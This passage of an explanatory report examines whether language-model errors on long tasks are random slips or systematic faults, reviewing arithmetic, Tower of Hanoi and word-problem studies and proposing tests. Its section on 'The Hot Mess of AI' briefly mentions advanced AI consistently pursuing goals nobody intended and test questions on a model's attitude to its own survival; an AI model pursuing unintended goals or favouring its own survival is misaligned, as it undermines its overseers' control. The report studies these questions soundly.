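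The position of the first error is further evidence. If errors are independent, the first one should never be more likely near the end of a trace than near the beginning. GPT-4o got 76.4% of traces entirely right and wrote 112.5 correct steps on average before its first error, out of a possible 125.8, so its failed traces fell short by about 56 steps on average. The same calculation gives about 104 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so GPT-4o's first errors came much closer to the end. Sun and colleagues read GPT-4o's traces and found that it often failed near the end by skipping steps.

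### Steps that never happen

Skipped steps are hard to explain as random errors in the operations, because a slip in an addition produces a wrong number but the procedure continues. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) looked for departures from the procedure, such as skipped steps. They gave 15 models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, in which each step combined two earlier results. The average accuracy of the first answer fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

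This average does not fit independent errors either. If errors were independent, an error rate that gives 63% accuracy at 5 steps would give about one correct answer in 6,500 at 95 steps. But the average mixes models of very different ability, and it also mixes operations. Accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on additions and subtractions than on multiplications and divisions. Either mixture would flatten the curve, as in the table of easy and hard problems.

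The kinds of failure are more informative than the accuracy curve. Accuracy fell by 43 points between 5 and 95 steps. Outputs with no answer in the required form account for about 25 points of that drop, and wrong answers for about 18. Models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. The share of outputs with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 points for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and by 54 points for a small Qwen3 model.

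Panda and colleagues counted steps by searching for labels in the models' output, so a model that did the work without labelling it would appear to have skipped it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often answered with few visible steps at any length. Unlabelled work cannot explain the missing answers, although some of those may have occurred because models didn't follow the required format.

Independent random errors in the arithmetic do not explain why a model would leave a procedure unfinished. Random slips could still be the cause if keeping track of the current step is an operation that sometimes fails. A model might also have learned to stop early because long worked calculations are rare in its training text, which would be closer to a wrong rule than to a random slip.

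Two later experiments suggest that keeping track of their place in a task is a distinct weak point for models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models write down a counter and read it back at every step, and inserted blocks of text into the context. The blocks damaged the counter far more than they damaged the work within each step. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls, and presents the result as evidence that errors need not compound over long tasks. It made exact arithmetic reliable by repeating individual operations and comparing the results. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the remaining slips in that experiment included mistakes about which round the model had reached.

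### Carries in a small network

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), Jelassi, Wu and colleagues trained small transformers on sums of numbers with up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. One of their best networks got 98.3% of 15-digit sums right but only 18.2% of 20-digit sums. If each column were a step with the same independent chance of error, the network would have got about 97.7% of the 20-digit sums right.

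Another network got 57% of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its failures involved at least three carries, two of them in consecutive columns. Beyond that threshold, more carries or longer runs of them made no difference.

The threshold is weak evidence because few sums lie below it. A random sum of two 20-digit numbers averages about ten carries. Only about one in 1,500 has fewer than three, and about 98% have two in a row. If Jelassi and colleagues tested random sums here, as they did elsewhere, nearly all the sums the model got right met the same condition as the ones it got wrong.

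The flat part of the curve is based on far more sums and is more informative. If each carry had an independent chance of failing, an accuracy of 57% at ten carries would mean about 71% at six and 46% at fourteen. Jelassi and colleagues found no such decline. The flat part also rules out the simplest procedural bug, an inability to handle two carries in a row, because the network solved most sums that contain them.

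On balance, the result favours a partial procedure over slips in carrying. The network had learned something that worked well beyond five digits but broke down between 15 and 20. Its wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly in the two leading places, which suggests that it had trouble with the far end of long numbers. A threshold like the one in Raju and Netrapalli's formula could also make accuracy fall suddenly with length, so this evidence doesn't rule out a different kind of noise.

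### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most public argument about step counts began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple. They tested models that write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. Two of these were the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left together. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size.

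Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general reasoning abilities.

Part of the collapse comes from measuring the puzzle's size by its number of disks. A Tower of Hanoi with N disks needs 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and, if the error rate per move is constant, roughly squares the accuracy. The table shows the accuracy that an error rate of 0.1% per move would produce.

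| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Plotted against disks, this looks like a solver that suddenly stops reasoning. Plotted against moves, it is the ordinary independent-error curve.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made a similar calculation for tokens. A model that is 99.99% accurate per token has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. The *Comment* presented this as a consequence of strict grading, but objected that such calculations ignore a model's ability to adjust to its own limits. It also noted that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. The objection about River Crossing is correct, but much of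 their case still stands, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Critics also argued that the models had reached their output limit. At about 5 tokens per move, the full list of moves takes about 5,000 tokens for 10 disks and 82,000 for 14. Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000, so the limit could matter for the largest puzzles but not at 8 disks, where the failures began. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no model was cut off. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) split the puzzle into stages, and success still declined as disks were added. Output limits therefore do not explain the decline in general.

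A constant error rate does not explain all of the results either. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first error around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it should have solved 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, only 73% of the time, but it was nearly perfect. With 12 disks, it failed before move 50, although the first 50 moves should be no harder than with 10 disks if the model uses the same algorithm. With a constant error rate, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, which is wide enough that a few attempts could differ this much by chance. An average over all 25 attempts would be much less likely to.

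Sinha and colleagues think the dispute is about two different abilities, knowing a plan and carrying it out. They argue that a model which follows the correct plan for many moves knows the plan and later fails at carrying it out. Giving such a model the algorithm would not help, and Shojaee and colleagues found that it did not. Raju and Netrapalli's results with the algorithm in the prompt support this reading for the Tower of Hanoi. It does not fit River Crossing, where each move requires a search and Claude failed by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training. If so, unfamiliarity is part of the explanation.

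Models do worse on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and objections about output limits and impossible puzzles have not overturned that finding. The conclusion that the models were not reasoning has held up less well. The length at which performance declined was not a fixed limit either. When Sinha and colleagues had models add many dictionary values in one turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

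### What counts as a step

The number of steps depends on the procedure, so counting steps assumes something about how the solver works. A shift cipher, for example, takes fewer steps with a formula than by counting along the alphabet. In the dictionary test, a solver that adds 2,176 values one after another performs 2,175 additions, each depending on the last. A solver that adds the values in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, performs the same number of additions in 12 rounds. If each addition can fail independently, the two solvers have the same accuracy. If errors come from carrying a total over a long chain, the second should do much better. Comparing their accuracy would show whether the number of additions or the length of the chain matters.

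The steps must also be similar in difficulty. Panda and colleagues found that letting a step use results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the latest ones, lowered accuracy by about 24 points over the same range of lengths. In their multiplication procedures, some results exceeded 10^190, so later steps involved much larger numbers. An accuracy curve from such procedures combines the effects of the number of operations and their difficulty. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long a person would need for it. That time can't be converted into an error rate per step without knowing how many steps the model takes.

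To isolate the effect of the number of operations, a researcher has to change that number while holding other things fixed. Adding a 3-digit number to a 20-digit number requires an answer about as long as adding two 20-digit numbers, but most columns need only copying or a carry. If a model fails equally often on both, the length of the text matters more than the number of additions. Each model needs its own curve, and each step its own score, because averages over models and scores for whole answers hide differences between models and between steps.

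With these precautions, a step curve can rule out some explanations. Near-perfect accuracy on short problems rules out a bug that applies to every problem. Accuracy well below 100% on the shortest problems, as with Llama on short programs, suggests failures that the step count does not capture. If accuracy stays flat as one kind of step becomes more frequent, as it did with carries in Jelassi and colleagues' network, slips in that kind of step are not the main cause. A steady exponential decline is the least informative result, because independent slips, a misremembered fact and an incomplete set of rules would all produce it.

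## Which inputs fail, and whether they fail again

On random 50-column sums, a solver who slips in 2% of columns and a solver who has learned that 7 + 8 is 14 both get 36% right. Giving them the same sums again shows which is which, because only the careless solver will get a different set of sums wrong.

### Running each problem ten times

Suppose an observer gives each solver 100 sums, ten times each, and counts the right answers to each sum. The careless solver has a 36% chance of being right on each attempt, so she averages 3.6 right answers per sum. About 82 of her sums will have between two and five right answers, and only about one will have none. The solver with the wrong fact will get about 36 sums right all ten times and the other 64 wrong all ten times.

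The variance of the counts, their average squared distance from the mean, measures this difference. For n attempts at accuracy μ, the careless solver's variance is nμ(1 − μ), here 10 × 0.36 × 0.64 = 2.3. For the solver with the wrong fact it is n²μ(1 − μ), or 23. With 100 sums, the careless solver's measured variance would rarely fall outside 1.7 to 2.9 by chance, so the observer can easily tell the two solvers apart.

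A solver may also fall between these extremes. If the chance of success differs from problem to problem with variance V, the variance of the counts is

nμ(1 − μ) + n(n − 1)V.

Dividing V by its largest possible value, μ(1 − μ), gives the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. This correlation is 0 for the careless solver and 1 for the solver with the wrong fact. In this example, a variance of 8 would mean a correlation of 0.27.

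Problems of unequal length raise the variance even if every error is a slip. If half the problems need 10 steps and half need 100, a solver who slips on 2% of steps gets 82% of the short ones and 13% of the long ones right. The variance is 13, about five times what it would be if all the problems were equally hard. The test problems should therefore all need the same number of steps.

### Networks that repeat every answer

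At temperature 0, the ten answers to each problem are either all right or all wrong, so at 36% accuracy the variance in the number of right answers per problem is 23, whatever the cause of the errors. Even noise that depends only on the input, as in Raju and Netrapalli's model, would look systematic in this test. A higher temperature solves only part of the problem, because it varies the choice of tokens while the weights and the question stay the same.

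For such a network, a random error has to be defined differently, as one that no feature relevant to the task predicts. In arithmetic, the relevant features are the digits, the carries and the lengths of the numbers, and the irrelevant ones include the names in a word problem. Some irrelevant features do predict failure, as the probability of the answer did for GPT-4 on ciphers, so an observer has to check for those separately.

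The test must therefore change the irrelevant details and keep the calculation. It could present 64 − 31 as a bare calculation, as an instruction to subtract 31 from 64, and as a story about apples. The model will probably miss different calculations in each wording if its errors depend on the exact text, but mostly the same ones if they depend on the digits. Changing the numbers while keeping the structure, as VanLehn did with his paired subtraction problems, then distinguishes a wrong fact from a wrong rule.

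| Cause of the failure | Same text again, temperature above 0 | New wording, same numbers | New numbers, same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip from a random choice of token | Usually gone | Usually gone | Usually gone |
| Noise tied to the exact text | Mostly repeats | Usually gone | Usually gone |
| Faulty part, such as one wrong fact | Repeats | Repeats | Usually gone |
| Procedural bug | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
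| Gap in a heuristic ensemble | Mostly repeats | Mostly repeats | Depends on which rules apply |

However, a seemingly irrelevant change to a problem can alter the method a model uses. Llama 3 8B solved many more multiplications written as Python code than written as bare symbols in Naganna and colleagues' study, and Gemma-2-2b added more accurately when the longer number came first. It is therefore safer to test several similar wordings than one very different one.

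*Latent Coherence* (2026) uses this design to test whether a model's probability judgments obey the law of total probability, under which the chance of an event must equal the average of its chances in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. For some items, the model answers the same question with three openings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The paper treats each wording's departure from the law as a persistent part plus wording noise. Departures of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 would be all noise, and three departures of 0.3 would be all persistent error. But the openings differ by only a few words, so switching between them may change only a little of the noise that depends on the text.

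### Failures that cluster on one number

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied names and numbers on a much larger scale. They turned nine grade-school word problems into templates with about 100,000 variants each. In one template, the solver has to find how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given the total number of balls, the fraction that are golf balls, and the fraction of the golf balls that are blue. The juggler's name, the place, the number of balls and both fractions can change.

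The researchers tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b set to reason briefly. They ran the models at temperatures of 0.7 or 1 and stored 16 to 40 answers per variant. They used majority voting to decide whether a model failed on a variant, drawing a number of these answers at random and taking the most common one. They counted ties as failures.

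Many of the failures that remained involved one particular number. The table gives the clearest case for each model.

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of variants with this value | Share of failures with this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Sugar in a drink | 1 part water | 6.7% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Blue golf balls | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 3.2% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Pineapple harvest | 35 units of land | 11% | 81% |

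Names, drinks and places, by contrast, were spread roughly evenly among the failures. Noise tied to the exact text would not produce this pattern, because the same numbers led to errors whatever the surrounding words.

Kim and colleagues measured how much failures clustered at particular parameter values with the *total variation distance*. For each parameter, they compared the share of failures at each value with the share expected if failures were spread evenly, added up the absolute differences and halved the total. The distance is 0 when failures are spread evenly and 1 − 1/m when they all have the same value, where m is the number of possible values. The largest distance for each combination of model and template ranged from 0.21 to 0.98. The paper says most of these reach 0.9, but only 6 of the 17 in its table do.

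This distance comes out too high when there are few failures. With 16 votes, Qwen failed on about 20 of the 90,720 variants of a problem about mist covering a city. One number in that problem has 70 possible values, and 20 failures scattered over them at random would give a distance of about 0.75. The largest distance reported for this case is 0.91, so the failures do cluster somewhat, but much less than 0.91 suggests. The distance also grows with the number of votes, which the researchers interpret as random errors disappearing. Part of this growth would occur anyway, because more votes leave fewer failures.

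A second measurement is less affected by this problem. To estimate rare failure rates with fewer runs, the researchers wrote a program that learns which values to test. It starts with random variants, gives more weight to the values that occur in the failures, and repeats this ten times. The final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. If the values did not predict failure, the program would be no more efficient than testing variants at random. For Gemini on the pineapple problem with 16 votes, random testing would have needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. For Gemini on a problem about popcorn, where the failure rate was 2.6%, the program did not reduce the number of runs needed.

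Kim and colleagues left out 9 of the 27 combinations of model and template (four for gpt-oss and five for Gemini) because they saw no failures in them. They expect that a larger test would reveal clusters in these too, but they have not shown it. The three cases in the table above are the most striking examples, not typical ones.

### What majority voting removes

Majority voting removes errors that rarely recur, so the failures that remain are mostly repeatable. Suppose a model gets one variant wrong on 10% of runs and another on 60%. If a variant fails when at least 8 of 16 runs give a wrong answer, the first fails about 0.006% of the time and the second 86% of the time. If the wrong answers differ from one another, they split the vote, and the right answer wins more often.

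In the pineapple problem, a farmer has, for example, 35 units of land with 43 pineapples on each, and the solver has to multiply the units of land, the pineapples per unit and the harvests per year. With 4 votes, Gemini failed on 0.87% of variants, and the program that learned from earlier failures was hardly more efficient than random testing. With 16 votes, Gemini failed on only 0.095%.

With 24 votes, the distances for land and for pineapples per unit were at their maximum, so every remaining failure must have involved the same two numbers. The researchers' examples show that these were 35 and 43. But 35 × 43 occurs in only one variant in 540 (0.185%), so with 4 votes it can account for at most about a fifth of the failures.

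For this problem, only the failures that remain after many votes fit Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the failures are "systematic, not random". Most of the failures with 4 votes were on other products and disappeared when the model had more attempts, as random slips do. The researchers say that their method may work less well without voting, because single answers fail less consistently.

### A repeated failure without a wrong procedure

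One variant requires multiplying 35 by 43, which gives 1,505. Gemini's first five answers were 1,505 once, 1,455 once and 1,495 three times. It set up the problem correctly each time and went wrong only in the multiplication. If its procedure for multiplying were wrong, other products should also fail repeatedly, but none did with 24 votes. The failure is therefore better described as a faulty part than as a wrong procedure, as when a solver remembers 13 − 8 as 6.

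With 16 votes, Gemini failed on only about half of the variants that contain 35 × 43. A single number predicts failure much less well, even if most failures share it. If all the failures with 8 votes had the value given in the table, Qwen would still fail on only 1.1% of the drinks with one part water, gpt-oss on 4.4% of the problems with 2/7, and Gemini on 1.1% of those with 35 units of land.

Some of the other repeated failures do come from wrong rules. In one variant of the drink problem, a recipe uses 15 teaspoons of sugar for every cup of water, and the teaspoons and cups add up to 736. The solver must find the number of teaspoons of sugar, which is 690, but in three of the first four answers Qwen converted the cups into teaspoons, which the problem does not require.

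gpt-oss made a similar mistake with 57 eggs and 7 tables that hold 7 eggs each. The tables hold 49, so 8 eggs are left over, but in six of eight answers gpt-oss divided 57 by 7 and gave the remainder, 1. This shortcut is right whenever the leftover eggs would not fill another table. It would be wrong in 22.5% of the variants of this template. With 8 votes, gpt-oss failed on only 0.35%, so it usually did not use the shortcut, or at least not in most of its answers. The wrong rule is real, but the model seldom follows it.

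A model can also fail on almost every run without giving the same wrong answer each time. In another problem, Gemini multiplied 19 by 264 eight times and got the right result, 5,016, once. The seven wrong results took five different values between 4,916 and 5,752. Whether this counts as one systematic failure or seven random ones depends on whether the test is that the problem fails again or that the same answer comes back.

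### Bias and variance for right-or-wrong answers

Statisticians separate these two kinds of error with the *bias-variance decomposition*. A bathroom scale that always shows 2 kg too much has only bias, while one whose readings scatter around the true weight has only variance. For numerical measurements, the average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance.

Answers that are simply right or wrong have no average, so the standard decomposition into bias and variance uses the most common answer instead. Bias is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and variance is the probability of giving a different answer. If the most common answer is right, every other answer is an error, so the error rate equals the variance. If it is wrong, a different answer may be right. For example, a model that answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 90% of the time has a bias of 1 and a variance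 of 10%, and its error rate is the bias minus the variance, or 90%.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore do not calculate a variance share from right-or-wrong scores. They use two other error measures, in which bias and variance always add up, and define *error incoherence* as

total variance / total error,

with both totals taken over all the questions in a set. The value is 0 if the model always repeats the same mistakes, and 1 if all its error comes from variation between runs.

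The simpler measure, the *Brier score*, represents an answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. The error is the squared distance between this list and the list for the right answer, and the bias is the squared distance between the average list and the list for the right answer. The researchers' main measure is based on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* and averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead. If a share g of the runs give the right answer and a share m give the most common answer, the incoherence of one question on this measure is about (1 − m)/(1 − g).

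The next table shows both measures for one question answered 30 times. The last column is the flip rate, the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

| Answers in 30 runs | Incoherence, Brier | Incoherence, Kullback-Leibler | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 right, 1 wrong | 97% | 100% | 3% |
| 18 right, 12 with the same wrong answer | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| 12 right, 18 with the same wrong answer | 40% | 67% | 40% |
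| 30 with the same wrong answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three wrong answers: 12, 10 and 8 times | 33% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, the solver never gives the right answer. It might have three wrong rules and choose among them at random, like the pupils who got stuck at the same place on two days but improvised differently. Even so, a third of its error is variance, or more than half on the main measure, so high incoherence isn't evidence that the solver has a correct procedure. The lookahead rule guesses between 808 and 708 for 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, so its error on that sum would also be almost all variance on the main measure, even though guessing is part of the rule.

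Conversely, a network at temperature 0 whose errors are scattered over the inputs with no visible pattern has an incoherence of 0 on repeated runs of the same text. Hägele and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their multiple-choice tests by changing the solved examples in the prompt as well as resampling.

### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele and colleagues asked how very capable AI systems will fail. Such a system might consistently pursue a goal nobody intended, which they compare to bias, or it might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal. They did the work mainly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic in the summer of 2025, so the models they tested are now old: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3.

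The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also included SWE-bench, in which the model repairs software and the researchers record which tests its code passes, and multiple-choice questions about a model's attitude to matters such as its own survival. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. In the main results for the three commercial models, each answer to a science question gave a probability for every option instead of choosing one.

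Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers sorted the questions by average reasoning length, incoherence rose from the shortest group to the longest on all the tasks. Accuracy also fell, so this comparison does not separate length from difficulty. For GPQA and SWE-bench, they therefore also split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

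Setting the models to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. When a model happens to reason for longer, it may therefore be having trouble with the question, and the reasoning itself need not cause the errors.

Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, and the bias stayed the same. Both results follow mathematically from averaging. Majority voting in Kim and colleagues' experiment removed inconsistent errors in much the same way.

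The results on model size were mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, but this trend was noisy. Errors on the hardest questions also became less consistent with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. In an opinion survey, the animals, humans, organisations and AI models that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as more incoherent by a separate group. The survey measured people's perceptions and contains no data on errors.

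In a further experiment, the researchers trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. But these networks ran at temperature 0, so the variation came from the 4,096 starting points. The variance therefore measures how errors differ between inputs, whereas in the language-model experiments it measures how they differ between attempts at the same question.

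### Criticisms of the measure

The most technical criticism of *The Hot Mess of AI* concerns its main measure, incoherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that if a model's most common answer is right, the bias almost vanishes and all the error counts as variance, however rarely the model gives a different answer. In the table above, a question with one wrong answer in 30 runs has an incoherence of 100%, the same as a question with 12 wrong answers.

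This affects single questions more than the published totals. Hägele and colleagues divide the summed variance by the summed error, so a question the model rarely gets wrong adds little to either. If a model gets 90 questions wrong 3% of the time and gives the same wrong answer to 10 others on every run, the incoherence is 100% for each of the 90 but 21% for the whole set. The objection also applies less directly to the results based on probabilities, where a model can divide its probability among several options.

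*An Investigation of Model Coherence* uses four alternatives: flip rate, entropy, self-disagreement and lapse rate. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread, and self-disagreement is how often two answers to the same question differ. The lapse rate is how often a model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right, which is the closest of the four to a rate of slips. It would be 3% for the question with one wrong answer in 30.

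Other critics objected to the conclusions about AI risk. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the technical definition of incoherence "uninteresting" and accuses the researchers of confusing it with the ordinary meaning of the word. Under that definition, a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias has high incoherence but hardly ever fails, and a broken model that always gives the same output is perfectly coherent. The essay also argues that the paper's abstract emphasised the few cases in which larger models were more incoherent, although incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments.

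One of the researchers replied that the accompanying blog post had been hasty and in parts sloppy, and revised it. The researcher accepted that the broken model counts as coherent, but defended the measure because it describes what errors look like, not how common they are. The researcher also called the rise of incoherence with task length "extremely robust" and its relation to intelligence complex. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call that relation "inconsistent". A co-author conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing name for consistency between samples, and the current paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

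*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* goes further and argues that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would also explain the results, so the results cannot support conclusions about the models. Question difficulty is one alternative that might explain part of the results. Harder questions take longer and leave a model less certain, so its answers vary more, whatever method it uses. Comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question partly answers this objection, because it holds the question fixed.

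That split still doesn't show what causes the variation. A model that follows one correct method has more chances to slip in a long run. A run may also be long because the model abandons one method and tries another, and its answers would then vary between runs even if it carried out every step correctly. A researcher would have to read the runs and compare their methods to distinguish these causes, because the variance is calculated only from the final answers.

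## What the wrong answers themselves show

Error incoherence and similar measures compare a model's answers with one another, but an observer can often learn more by asking which fault would have produced a particular wrong number.

The value of a wrong answer can point to a specific fault that the failure alone would not identify. For example, suppose a solver answers 5679006 for 555555 + 123456, which is 679011. The wrong answer is the exact sum of 5555550 and 123456, so the solver seems to have moved the first number one place to the left and then added correctly. A random seven-digit number would match this answer only once in nine million attempts.

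### Two mistakes in long additions

Bie and colleagues at Google sorted wrong answers in this way. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model to reply with only the sum. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and the open model Gemma 3 27B. Accuracy fell well below 100% for all of them as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, failing only when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

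The researchers looked for two mistakes. The first is *misalignment*, as in the example above. An answer counts as misaligned if at least its first six digits match the sum you would get by shifting one of the numbers up to ten places. At most 20 of the roughly one million possible six-digit beginnings meet this test, so a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. The test also counts answers that copy a number's first six digits and then go wrong, because shifting a number seven places or more usually gives a sum that begins with those digits. This probably matters little, since most of the shifts were of one or three places.

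The second mistake involves a *close carry*, a column whose total, including any carry from the right, is 9 or 10, so that it just misses or just reaches the threshold for sending a carry to the left. The researchers counted a close-carry error if the first wrong digit from the left was 1 too high and the column to its right totaled 9, or if the digit was 1 too low and that column totaled 10. For 10 + 19 = 29, any answer in the thirties qualifies.

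Chance matches are more common for this mistake. About one column in five is a close carry, so a random wrong digit would match the mistake about 2% of the time, and one that was always off by one would match it about 10% of the time. The next table shows how many of each model's errors were of either kind.

| Model | Errors of the two kinds | Usual misalignment | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
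| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | in either direction | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place | 1 |

Most of Claude's errors were close-carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the right one and sometimes thousands of digits long.

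The shift is usually one token long, which suggests that the models fetch a digit group next to the one they need. Bie and colleagues inferred the token lengths of Claude and Gemini from the token counts that the companies' software reports. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its software cuts numbers into groups of three from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. But the models with one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so uneven groups cannot be the only cause.

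Six matching digits are good evidence that a model can add columns but has paired the wrong ones. They don't show whether it would make the same mistake again, because the researchers did not compare repeated attempts at the same sum.

The two mistakes also differ in how much of the answer they affect. The *edit distance* between two numbers is the smallest number of digit insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one into the other. For numbers of 40 to 80 digits, most models' errors formed two groups, one a few edits from the right answer and made up mostly of close-carry errors, the other many edits away and made up mostly of misalignments. If each digit had the same independent chance of being wrong, the distances would form a single group. Counting wrong digits would be misleading, because one misalignment can make dozens of digits wrong.

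All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer or different errors. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal online comparison, each model multiplies seven pairs of numbers, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right in the June 2026 update, including the five for a pair of nine-digit numbers. But the comparison does not include long additions or sort errors by kind.

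### Coin flips in predictable places

Bie and colleagues also asked whether a model misses each close carry with the same probability p, regardless of whether it missed the others. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They kept only the answers that were right or contained a close-carry error, and chose p to match the model's accuracy on those. Then they counted how many close carries the model got right before its first miss.

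The independent-error model predicts how these counts should be distributed. If p is 5%, the model gets all 15 close carries right 46% of the time. The chance that its first miss comes at a given close carry falls steadily from 5% at the first to 2.4% at the last. The observed counts were often close to the prediction. Gemma 3 27B, the only model the researchers single out, fits particularly well. Several others missed the last close carry less often than predicted, which is consistent with their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

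This test is weaker than it may seem because p comes from the same answers, so only the shape of the distribution can be evidence for or against the model. That shape is almost flat when p is small. If p is 1%, the share of first misses falls from 1% at the first close carry to 0.87% at the last.

A solver with a fixed fault would also pass this test, just as a solver that has learned that 7 + 8 is 14 produces the same step curve as a careless one. For example, a solver that always gets the carry wrong when a 4 stands above a 5 would miss about 5% of the close carries in random sums. The test shows that the errors are spread over close carries as if at random, but not whether the model would make the same errors on a second attempt at the same sums.

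It is much easier to predict where an error could occur than whether it will. In a 75-digit sum, an observer can mark the 15 close carries in advance and say whether an error at each one would make the next digit too high or too low. Errors that cluster at those places are systematic in the sense that they favor certain inputs. But if the error rate p at each close carry is 5%, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and nothing in the test predicts which one it will miss. The location of errors can therefore suggest that they are systematic even when their distribution suggests that they are random.

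The clustering also doesn't show whether the procedure is correct. A correct procedure with an unreliable comparison would fail where the margin is smallest, and so would a shortcut that ignores the incoming carry, such as the one-digit lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues proposed.

### Splitting close carries by their digits

A further test could separate these two explanations. The test is this report's own proposal, and none of the studies named here has used it.

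The lookahead rule is uncertain only if the two digits in the next column add up to 9. Under the other explanation, the model computes the column's total, including the incoming carry, but is unreliable when it compares the total with 10. It should fail at totals of 9 and 10, whichever digits produce them.

| Sum of the two digits | Carry from the right | Total | Short lookahead | Noisy comparison |
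|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 8 | safe | safe |
| 8 | yes | 9 | safe | can fail |
| 9 | no | 9 | can fail | can fail |
| 9 | yes | 10 | can fail | can fail |
| 10 | no | 10 | safe | can fail |
| 10 | yes | 11 | safe | safe |

In 147 + 145 = 292, for example, the tens digits add up to 8 and the units carry. A noisy comparison could produce 392, but the lookahead rule could not. In 155 + 152 = 307, the tens digits add up to 10 and the units don't carry, so only a noisy comparison could produce 207.

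In random sums, the digits add up to 9 in about 53% of close carries. A model that looks only one column ahead should make all its close-carry errors in that group, while a model whose comparison is equally unreliable at all close carries should make about 53% of them there. Twenty errors would be enough to tell the two apart, since with a noisy comparison all twenty would fall in that group only about three times in a million. The models in Bie and colleagues' study made thousands of close-carry errors, but the study defines a close carry by the column total, which combines all four middle rows.

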